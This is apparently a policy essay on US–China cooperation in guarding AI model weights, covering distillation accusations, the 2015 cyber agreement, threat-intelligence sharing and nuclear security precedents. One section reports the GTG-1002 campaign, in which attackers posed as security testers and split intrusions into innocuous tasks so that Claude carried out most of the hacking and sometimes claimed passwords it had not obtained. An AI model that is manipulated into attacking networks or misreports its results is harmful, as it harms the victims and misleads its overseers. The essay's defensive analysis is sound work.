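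Publishing weights also creates a security problem. Many companies run copies of Qwen or Kimi that they downloaded from a hub or a mirror, and an attacker who replaces one of those files with a poisoned version could reach everyone who downloads it. Moonshot can publish a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. A user in Ohio can then compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with Moonshot's. This check passes Kerckhoffs's test, as long as the attacker can't replace the published hash too.

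Chinese companies were writing about model theft years ago. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. In one from 2021, several Chinese AI laboratories noted the risk of model theft. A later Tencent report recommended measures to protect weights and prevent internal leaks. A Chinese standards committee told providers to separate the systems that train models from those that serve users, partly for the same reason.

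The study found that the documents agree with American ones more on preventing theft of weights than on the general security of AI systems. The documents are better evidence of awareness than of good practice, and they predate R1. A company that has since decided to publish its models may care less about some of this advice.

### Copying a model through its answers

American officials' main complaint about Chinese open-weight developers is distillation, which weight security doesn't prevent. In distillation, a company with a weaker model sends many questions to a stronger one, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company still needs its own model, computers and engineers, but it saves much of the cost of producing good training examples, such as worked solutions to programming problems.

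Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, or about five kilobytes, the laboratories would have collected around 80 gigabytes of text. A hardware cap could stop that much data from leaving a weight enclave, but Anthropic sells the answers, so it has to let them out.

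Laboratories instead look for suspicious customers. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. A developer discovered the code, and Anthropic said it would remove it. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Alibaba banned employees from using the tool starting 10 July.

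Distillation detection of this kind fails Kerckhoffs's test, because a company that knows how the code works can evade detection. An American laboratory therefore has reason to hide from Chinese laboratories how it detects distillation, even if it is willing to discuss how to guard weights.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used 12 American models, including four versions of Claude, and Moonshot used 18, including Fable 5. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and sent them through proxy services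 that hid their origin. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but did not accuse it of directing it.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the account records belong to American companies that compete with the six. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that distillation was common practice, including among American companies. That is true, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but it doesn't rebut the American complaint, which is about companies distilling somebody else's model against its terms of use and through disguised accounts.

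It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese companies distil American models, they "can never get ahead of us". China's Commerce Ministry credits basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation across China's AI sector.

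Moonshot probably had too little time with Fable 5 for it to affect more than the last stages of Kimi K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and switched it off from 12 June until at least the end of the month. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it probably had less than four weeks to query the model. Moonshot had longer to use the other 17 models.

Test results don't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at writing attacks. This is plausible, because a model can learn only from the answers it is given, and American companies block many requests for attack code. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on abstract puzzles, which safeguards don't block, scoring 46 per cent against GPT-5.5's 79 per cent.

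A shortage of computing power could explain both weaknesses. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on weights.

Distillation has probably helped the six companies catch up, but nobody has published an experiment showing how much. A company would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers, and the accused companies have little reason to do so.

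The quarrel could also make it harder to cooperate against thieves. Bessent threatened to put companies that distil American models on the Entity List, and Just Security, an American law and policy website, published a proposal to use the list this way. If the Commerce Department added Moonshot, American laboratories would need a licence to warn it privately about a break-in, as they already do to warn Z.ai.

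### What is left to trade

An American laboratory that gave Moonshot its best advice on guarding weights might get little in return, because Moonshot has less experience of keeping a finished model secret for years. Moonshot would also use the advice mainly in the months before it releases each model's weights. A mutual promise not to steal weights would be just as uneven, because Anthropic would gain protection for its most valuable files, while Moonshot would gain it mostly for files it intends to give away.

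Chinese negotiators might still agree in return for something else, such as more American chips or an end to the threat of sanctions. But security engineers can't offer those things, so the exchange would depend on a wider political deal. The two sides have more equal stakes in protecting user data, training methods and published files. An American company that runs Qwen is as vulnerable to a poisoned copy as a Chinese company is.

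Open weights also limit how much American laboratories can hinder criminals by guarding their own models. A gang that fails to steal Mythos can download an open model instead. A model with two trillion parameters fills a terabyte even at four bits each, so running it takes serious hardware, but the gang can rent that. The developer can't cut off a gang that runs its own copy, or stop it from removing the safeguards. Even if every American laboratory reached SL5, criminals would probably get comparable abilities four to eight months after the public release of an American model, assuming Chinese companies kept publishing and the lag held.

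Those months still have value. If a new American model finds a flaw within a week of its release and maintainers repair it within the usual 90 days, users have a few weeks to install the repair before an open model catches up, four months after the release. If criminals steal the weights in that first week, defenders lose nearly all their head start. Good weight security preserves this head start with each new model.

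Judging by the backlog from Project Glasswing, repairs may be too slow to make full use of this advantage. But it may last longer for the most dangerous skills. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 could not produce the most serious kind of attack for any of the 41 Chrome flaws. Guarding the best models against criminals is therefore worth the effort, even though it only delays the danger.

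### If Beijing restricts its best models

The two sides would have more equal stakes if Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models. From June 2026 China's Commerce Ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that the limits could cover open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. In July the options still ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

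On 16 October the ministry published a draft. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, checkpoints, source code or training techniques of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- It took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same threshold as in the American rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

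ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition, but that four exceed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3.

The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors. But the draft may restrict less than it seems to, because it exempts technology that is already public and foreign customers could still use the covered models through websites and apps. The government also plans simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

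Developers could also publish early or build models with just under two trillion parameters. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the ministry took comments until 15 November.

If Beijing did refuse licences for the strongest models, their developers would have an exclusive asset to protect, as Anthropic does. They would have much more reason to isolate networks, limit outgoing data and vet staff carefully. Both sides could then gain from a common standard such as SL5, and from keeping new models away from criminals, who would no longer get a free Chinese equivalent a few months later.

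American intelligence would also have a new reason to steal Chinese weights. A Chinese laboratory that now has little to hide about how it guards its finished models would therefore start keeping those details secret. Its engineers might need Beijing's permission to share defensive research, since the draft also covers some cyber capabilities. No licence rule could recall the weights that Chinese companies have already published, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

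## The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement and the exchange of intelligence on AI crime

American and Chinese companies have unequal stakes in guarding model weights, but fraud gangs steal from people in both countries. A report on a gang describes the criminals and their tools, so it should be safer to share than a description of a laboratory's defences. The two governments agreed in 2015 to exchange this kind of information, which security specialists call threat intelligence, and their regular meetings about it ended two years later.

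### The agreement

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that President Obama was preparing sanctions over similar thefts. Segal and Laskai describe in *A New Old Threat* how Beijing then sent one of the Communist Party's highest officials to negotiate, so that the dispute would not spoil Xi Jinping's first state visit.

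Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. Each would also answer the other's requests for help against hackers in its own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well both sides responded, and could use a hotline if a request was held up.

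The 2015 pledge did not cover spying for national security. A state that stole an AI laboratory's model weights could therefore claim that it wanted them for military use, and the agreement included no way to verify that claim.

The two sides also talked about sharing technical evidence. In June 2016 they decided to exchange samples of malicious software regularly, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). In December they launched the hotline and proposed regular exchanges of samples and malicious network addresses, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The December proposal suggests that regular sharing had not really begun.

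### The cases that followed

Shortly before Xi's visit, American officials drew up a list of hackers they wanted China to detain. Chinese police arrested several people accused of stealing American companies' secrets to sell to Chinese state firms, according to JURIST's *China hackers arrested following request from US law enforcement* (2015). Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* (2015) called this China's first real action against commercial spying, but warned that the suspects might be hired hackers serving as scapegoats.

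At the first ministerial meeting, in December 2015, the two sides discussed the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds the records of federal employees. According to the Chinese account in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. Agreed on Fighting Cybercrimes* (2015), investigators had found that the theft was an ordinary crime with no state involvement. American officials had suspected the Chinese state, and outsiders could not compare the evidence.

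Cases went better when both governments wanted the same person caught. *Prospects for U.S.-China Cybercrime Cooperation* (Cheng, 2017) gives two earlier examples. Chinese police arrested a man who had broken into 300 email accounts for paying customers, and a Chinese tip led to the conviction of a New Yorker who ran 18 Chinese-language websites, some of which offered child abuse images. Cheng, a former federal prosecutor, also says that formal requests for evidence can take too long in cybercrime cases, where investigators must preserve data quickly. Direct contact between police officers is faster, but they need time to get to know one another.

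### Evidence of compliance

The best-known count of Chinese hacking is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai.

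It is hard to credit the agreement with most of this decline, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The company also saw 13 groups break into American, European and Japanese corporate networks in roughly the nine months after the agreement.

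FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, which depended partly on who its customers were. A group that had learned to hide better would have appeared to have stopped. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, intending all along to continue once they were harder to catch. Still, American intelligence officials could see more than FireEye, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that they quietly agreed that activity had fallen.

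In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was violating the agreement but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. The agreement, backed by the threat of sanctions, most likely helped to prolong a lull that had already begun.

Neither government formally ended the arrangement. The Trump administration replaced the ministerial meetings with a broader dialogue, which met in October 2017. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) says that both sides reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, kept the hotline and hoped to meet again in 2018. They did not meet that year, as a trade war and new American hacking charges damaged relations. Neither side has published how often it used the hotline or how many samples it shared, so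 outsiders can't judge whether the exchange protected anyone.

### What a threat-intelligence record reveals

A threat-intelligence record typically has four parts. Each describes the attacker, but a careful reader can also learn something about whoever collected it.

| Part | How it helps the recipient | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts**, such as an email address or digital wallet | Police can ask who opened them | Which of the gang's accounts the sender has found, and so which it has missed |
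| **Network addresses** of the gang's computers | Companies can block them, and police can seize the machines | Where the sender can observe traffic |
| **Malicious files**, or hashes that identify them | Other companies can search for the same files | Which victim supplied the file, if the gang made a different copy for each |
| **Methods**, such as the order of steps in an attack | Defenders can recognise the gang after it changes computers | What behaviour the sender's detection rules look for |

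Knowledge of a gang's methods stays useful to defenders longest, because the gang can replace a network address in minutes but has to retrain its people to change its methods. A detailed account of those methods is often the most revealing part of the record.

Senders can restrict a record with a handling label. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Only the named recipients may see a record marked red. Recipients may share an amber record with people in their own organisation and its clients who need it, a green record with other defenders, and a clear record with anyone.

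The labels have no legal force and rely on the recipient's good faith, which is weak protection against a state. The Chinese delegation at the first ministerial meeting included the Ministry of State Security, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), so American officials were discussing hacking in front of an agency that employs hackers. The sender therefore has to remove anything it would not want an intelligence officer to read.

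### A fraud report in two versions

Suppose an American developer finds a gang using its chatbot to pose as an investment adviser. The gang has defrauded pensioners in Ohio and Chengdu, and the developer wants Chinese police to help stop it.

| | Full report | Version for Chinese police |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts** | 40 chatbot accounts with their sign-up emails and payment cards | The two digital wallets to which victims sent money |
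| **Addresses** | 11 addresses from which the gang used the chatbot | The address of its fake trading website |
| **Files** | The gang's prompts and its fake trading app | The app, which victims downloaded from the website |
| **Methods** | The gang pastes one script into many accounts and changes the adviser's name, which set off an alarm | The gang uses AI to write to victims in English and Mandarin |
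| **Dates** | First use on 3 March, alarm on 12 March | Active in March |
| **Source** | A tip from another American developer | Removed |

A victim could have seen nearly everything in the second version, so it reveals very little about the developer's monitoring. It still gives the police a website to take down and wallets to trace. An intelligence service would have learned from the exact dates that a new set of accounts can work for about nine days before anybody notices.

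The police do not get the 11 addresses, which may be the best lead to the people using the accounts. The developer could give them to the FBI, which could later confirm a single address if Chinese investigators had already found a suspect. The developer should also close the 40 accounts before sending anything, just as a company should repair its own servers before warning a rival about a flaw. Then the gang can't keep using the chatbot if somebody warns its members.

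Removing detail works less well over a long series of reports. A Chinese intelligence service that runs accounts on the same chatbot could search a hundred fraud reports for its own tricks. If none of those tricks appeared, it might conclude that the developer wasn't detecting them.

Requests for help can expose the side that receives them too. In a hypothetical case from Brookings, China asks the United States to investigate ten hacking campaigns. American officials recognise eight as crimes, one as related to human rights work and one as probably a secret American operation against the Chinese military. If they help with only the eight crimes, China can guess who is behind the tenth campaign. They could avoid this by sometimes refusing ordinary criminal cases too, but that would protect criminals and make the exchange less useful.

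### Where reports on AI crime go now

AI developers publish some of what they find about misuse of their models. OpenAI has issued regular reports since February 2024. In 2025, it found accounts translating messages for a romance and investment scam. It shared its findings with Meta, which linked the activity to what looked like a new scam compound in Cambodia. Neither company could see the whole fraud, because the gang wrote its messages with OpenAI's product and met its victims on Meta's. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to release it unless they paid.

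Anyone in China can read these reports, but the more useful details are usually shared privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about threats and flaws in advanced AI. No Chinese company was a member, so Alibaba would not have received a warning sent only to members, even if the same gang was using Alibaba's models.

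The United States and China both belong to Interpol. In a 2024 operation called Synergia II, Interpol passed suspicious network addresses to police in 95 countries, and Hong Kong's police took more than 1,000 servers offline. Many of the addresses came from private security companies. Recipients of a combined list can't easily tell who spotted which server, and a country that supplies information can choose which other members see it. But Interpol's constitution bars it from political and military matters, so it is of little use when the suspect is a state.

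The UN Convention against Cybercrime may eventually add another channel. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it at its opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and very few signatories had ratified it by early 2026. It would require members to keep a contact point open 24 hours a day and to preserve electronic evidence on request, which would address Cheng's complaint about slowness. A state could still refuse a request that threatened its security. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use the convention to pursue dissidents and honest security researchers.

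The United States has instead promoted the older Budapest Convention, which China has not joined. The two countries can still cooperate without a common treaty, and in 2026 they did so more openly than they had for years. The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *ФБР под руководством Пателя налаживает беспрецедентные связи с Китаем и рф* (2026) summarises a Reuters interview in which FBI director Kash Patel described joint raids and visits. In May the FBI, Chinese police and Dubai police raided an online fraud centre in the United Arab Emirates. The FBI reported about 300 arrests and $300 million seized, while Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) gives 276 suspects.

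Fraud gangs also have to move stolen money across borders. Bucknall and colleagues cite recent American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency as an example of rivals managing a danger that neither can control alone. Payment records suit this kind of exchange because a list of transfers between wallets doesn't reveal how an AI company detects misuse.

FBI director Patel and China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, promised closer cooperation when they met in Beijing in July, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). Some American counter-intelligence officials worry that the FBI could give away sensitive information by cooperating. That September, the two governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents.

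### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 report describes a case that could not have gone through any of these police channels. In mid-September the company detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude to break into networks. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a small number of cases.

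The group persuaded Claude that the work was authorised security testing, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. If its attribution is right, sending Chinese police the kind of report used for fraud would have made no sense, because they would have had no reason to arrest hackers working for their own government. The hackers could also have learned which of their accounts Anthropic had linked. Even the version that is safe to send about a criminal gang would have served no purpose, since there was no partner to act on it.

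Several security researchers criticised the public report for giving few technical details. It contained no network addresses or file hashes, so other companies could not use it to search their own systems, and outsiders could not check the attribution. Anthropic also corrected a claim that the hackers had made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands in total, often several per second.

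The criticism is fair on attribution, because a company that publicly accuses a state should give readers a way to judge the evidence. It is less convincing on file hashes. The group mostly used ordinary, freely available testing tools, so hashes of those would have flagged many honest testers. Anthropic could have published some addresses after closing the accounts, but that would have shown the group which of its computers were now useless. It may have shared them privately with defenders, which would provide most of the benefit without alerting the hackers.

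### Criminals who work for states

A sender of intelligence on AI crime has to be able to tell a criminal gang from a state operation, and FireEye's analysts often couldn't. They found government and military hackers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals among the groups they followed, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. Some people do both state and criminal work. In 2020 American prosecutors charged members of the Chinese group APT41 with breaking into more than 100 companies and organisations. Security companies had linked the group to state espionage, and some of its members also stole virtual money from video game companies.

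A report about such people could reach their employer. In the clearest known case, American prosecutors said in 2017 that two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had directed criminals who broke into Yahoo and took data on at least 500 million accounts. One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted through Interpol. The officers used him instead of arresting him, and gave him information to help him avoid foreign police. The two officers worked in the FSB unit that served as the FBI's contact in Moscow for cybercrime.

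Sharing intelligence with the Ministry of Public Security, the FBI's present partner in China, carries a similar risk. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged two of the ministry's officers along with employees of i-Soon, a hacking contractor. They alleged that i-Soon billed China's security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The Ministry of Public Security also has to deal with the gangs that rob pensioners in Chengdu, so it has good reason to act on a list of the gangs' wallets. But if it were given the names of the gangs' best hackers, it might recruit them.

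## Nuclear security cooperation between rivals as a precedent

Nuclear rivals have helped each other with their defences, which goes further than exchanging reports on criminals. The United States explained to the Soviet Union how to lock a nuclear weapon, paid for fences and alarms around Russian nuclear stores, and worked with Chinese scientists on guarding nuclear material. This history is only partly encouraging for AI security, because the Americans had little reason to steal the weapons and material they were helping to guard, whereas a rival state would very much want an American laboratory's model weights.

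### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that interrupts a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until somebody enters the right code. The people who keep the codes are usually far from the weapon, so a terrorist who steals it, or an officer who decides to start a war alone, can't set it off.

The United States wanted such locks because it had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allies' aircraft. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Early locks used a four-digit code, which has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief who needed ten seconds for each could try them all in about 28 hours. Later versions shut down after a few wrong attempts, and engineers put them inside the warhead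 to make them hard to bypass.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with Moscow in the early 1960s, and could do so because the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Soviet Union built its own locks, and it is unclear how much the American explanation influenced their design.

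The basic idea of the lock passes Kerckhoffs's test, because only the code has to stay secret. A Soviet engineer who understood the principle still couldn't have opened an American lock, and would have needed an American weapon even to try. A drawing of where the lock sits inside a warhead would have been riskier to share, because it would also have shown how the warhead works.

China later asked for the same help and didn't get it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the episode in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought back a request for PAL technology. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.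 Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

The legal argument for refusing China was weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. A better objection would have been that by the 1980s good locks were built so closely into their warheads that useful advice might have revealed American designs. The refusal may not have kept the technology from China for long, since by 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped.

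Pakistan was a harder case, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani weapon, and debated whether to offer permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorised use. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had decided against offering PALs, but had spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch that let Washington turn their weapons off, which is much like the worry that a jointly built security tool would contain a backdoor.

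The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several of these episodes in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a state can share a simple safety device by explaining it, but that sharing a complex one takes long, practical contact between scientists, which requires trust and exposes more information. His argument fits the history of PALs fairly well, and it is discouraging for AI laboratories, whose security is complex and constantly changing.

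### Fences and scales in Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia was left with hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The buildings that held this material were designed mainly to keep foreign spies out and were much less able to stop an underpaid employee from stealing it. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in more than 20 small thefts. The institute's records allowed for a few per cent of the uranium to be lost in processing, and he stayed within that margin. Police found the uranium only because they arrested him along with some neighbours suspected of stealing batteries.

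American and Russian laboratories began working together on material protection, control and accounting. *Protection* keeps intruders out with fences, motion sensors, stronger doors and guards. *Control* limits what insiders can do. Two people must enter a vault together, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and detectors at the exits pick up radiation. *Accounting* means weighing the material, labelling every container and regularly comparing the stock with the records. Better accounting might have caught Smirnov, because precise scales make small losses easier to detect.

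Russia did not want Americans inside its most secret buildings, and the Americans did not want to pay for equipment they couldn't see, so they compromised. At some sites, Russian staff installed the equipment and sent photographs, videotapes or signed statements as proof, although a photograph is weaker proof than a visit. The Russian defence ministry also tested fences and sensors at a training centre in Sergiev Posad, north of Moscow, before installing them around warhead stores. American engineers could therefore learn whether a sensor worked without learning exactly where it stood at each store.

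The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that the Department of Energy had spent about $1.3 billion on the work and counted 175 buildings as secured, most of them in Russia. The departments of Energy and Defense had spent about $920 million more on 62 Russian warhead sites. The auditors complained that the Department of Energy counted buildings as secured after only the first, limited improvements. The joint plan also left out two sites that held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. Nobody can count the thefts the programme prevented, so these totals show only how much equipment it installed.

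Nearly two decades after the Soviet collapse, the American specialist Pregenzer (2009), in *U.S. / Russia Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, told a Moscow conference that this cooperation was essential to reducing the nuclear and radiological threat. But Russia increasingly disliked being treated as a recipient of aid, and relations collapsed when it annexed Crimea in March 2014. That December, Russian officials told an American delegation that Russia would guard its own sites without American help from 2015, the Boston Globe reported. They were still willing to help bring highly enriched uranium back from third countries, which kept material away from terrorists without letting Americans into Russian buildings.

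### The exchanges with Chinese laboratories

Hecker first went to China in March 1994, partly to find out whether its nuclear material was as badly guarded as Russia's. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing, he found lax or non-existent safety and security practices. That July the State Department approved exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, but at first limited them to arms control and non-proliferation. Hecker had also wanted them to cover basic science and the safety of the weapons.

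The US-China lab-to-lab programme was far smaller than the Russian one. Prindle (1998) explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that each side contributed its own share and that no American money went to China. Officials from six American agencies and offices, including the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw the programme.

Its main project was a week-long demonstration at the civilian institute in June 1998. The two sides set up a vault-like room with real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and instruments that can measure nuclear material without opening its container. The Americans brought sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software. Chinese officials and nuclear managers could then see how the parts worked together, without either side having to show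 the other how it guarded its own weapons.

Some proposals failed because innocent-looking data could reveal too much. The Americans suggested jointly studying ground tremors from mining, so that monitoring stations wouldn't mistake them for nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it worried the data might help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been.

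### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended within a year of the demonstration. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had improved China's rockets. In October 1998 it extended its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, an informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

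In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Lee spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and received an apology from the judge. The newspaper later conceded that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious, but he says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

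The report also criticised the exchanges, suggesting that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper control. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Livermore was defending its own conduct, but Prindle had described the same layers of oversight before the scandal broke. The exchanges also seem an unlikely source of the W-88 leak, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the joint workshops began in 1996. However, Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos earlier, so the dates don't rule out every contact as the source.

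Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and called several of its conclusions unwarranted. According to Hecker, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. The panel's assessment seems the most balanced because the panel accepted that the theft occurred without assuming that the exchanges caused it.

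American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the American weapons laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The general had personal reasons to insist, because many people in China had also believed the Cox Report and concluded that the country's celebrated weapons scientists had merely copied American work.

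### The centre in Beijing

Civilian cooperation survived. The United States and China held a second demonstration in 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities in China that held radioactive materials. In 2010 Presidents Obama and Hu announced a nuclear security training centre, and their governments signed an agreement on it the following January, according to Pacific Forum. Physics Today's *US—China nuclear cooperation* (2011) reported that the United States would supply security equipment and expertise. The centre opened on the outskirts of Beijing in March 2016.

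It is less clear how far this reached the Chinese military sites that had first worried Hecker. He believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on its knowledge. But he also says the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, since they lost direct contact with it after the Cox Report. Working only at civilian sites protected military secrets on both sides, but it also meant the Americans couldn't check the military sites, which mattered most.

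### Why the sharing was possible

The cooperation depended on both governments fearing the same thieves. Russia had caught people like Smirnov, so it needed little persuading. Chinese officials at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was a problem for other countries, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. The approaching Olympics probably helped. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments discussed keeping AI models from terrorists, and they would need a similar shared fear to do it.

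Holding demonstrations at civilian vaults and training grounds made it easier to keep secrets, because nobody had to expose a warhead store to show how a sensor worked. Most of the equipment was also generic. Any government could buy a motion detector or write accounting software, so the Americans revealed little by explaining theirs.

The devices also had to be separable from what they guarded. Fences and early PALs didn't reveal the design of the warheads they protected. As PALs became part of the warhead, sharing them became riskier.

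These limits made the exchange less appealing to the Chinese side. A senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The academy cared much more about collaborating on basic science. A partner may have so little interest in safe topics that the exchange depends on its hope of something better later.

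### Applying this to model weights

Some of the practical measures have close equivalents in an AI laboratory, as the draft standard for SL5 shows.

| | Nuclear store | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection** | Fences, sensors and guards | An isolated network in a guarded building |
| **Control** | Two people in the vault, radiation detectors at the exits | Two people for critical operations, a hardware cap on outgoing data |
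| **Accounting** | Weighing and labelling the material, then comparing it with the records | Logs of who opened or copied the file |

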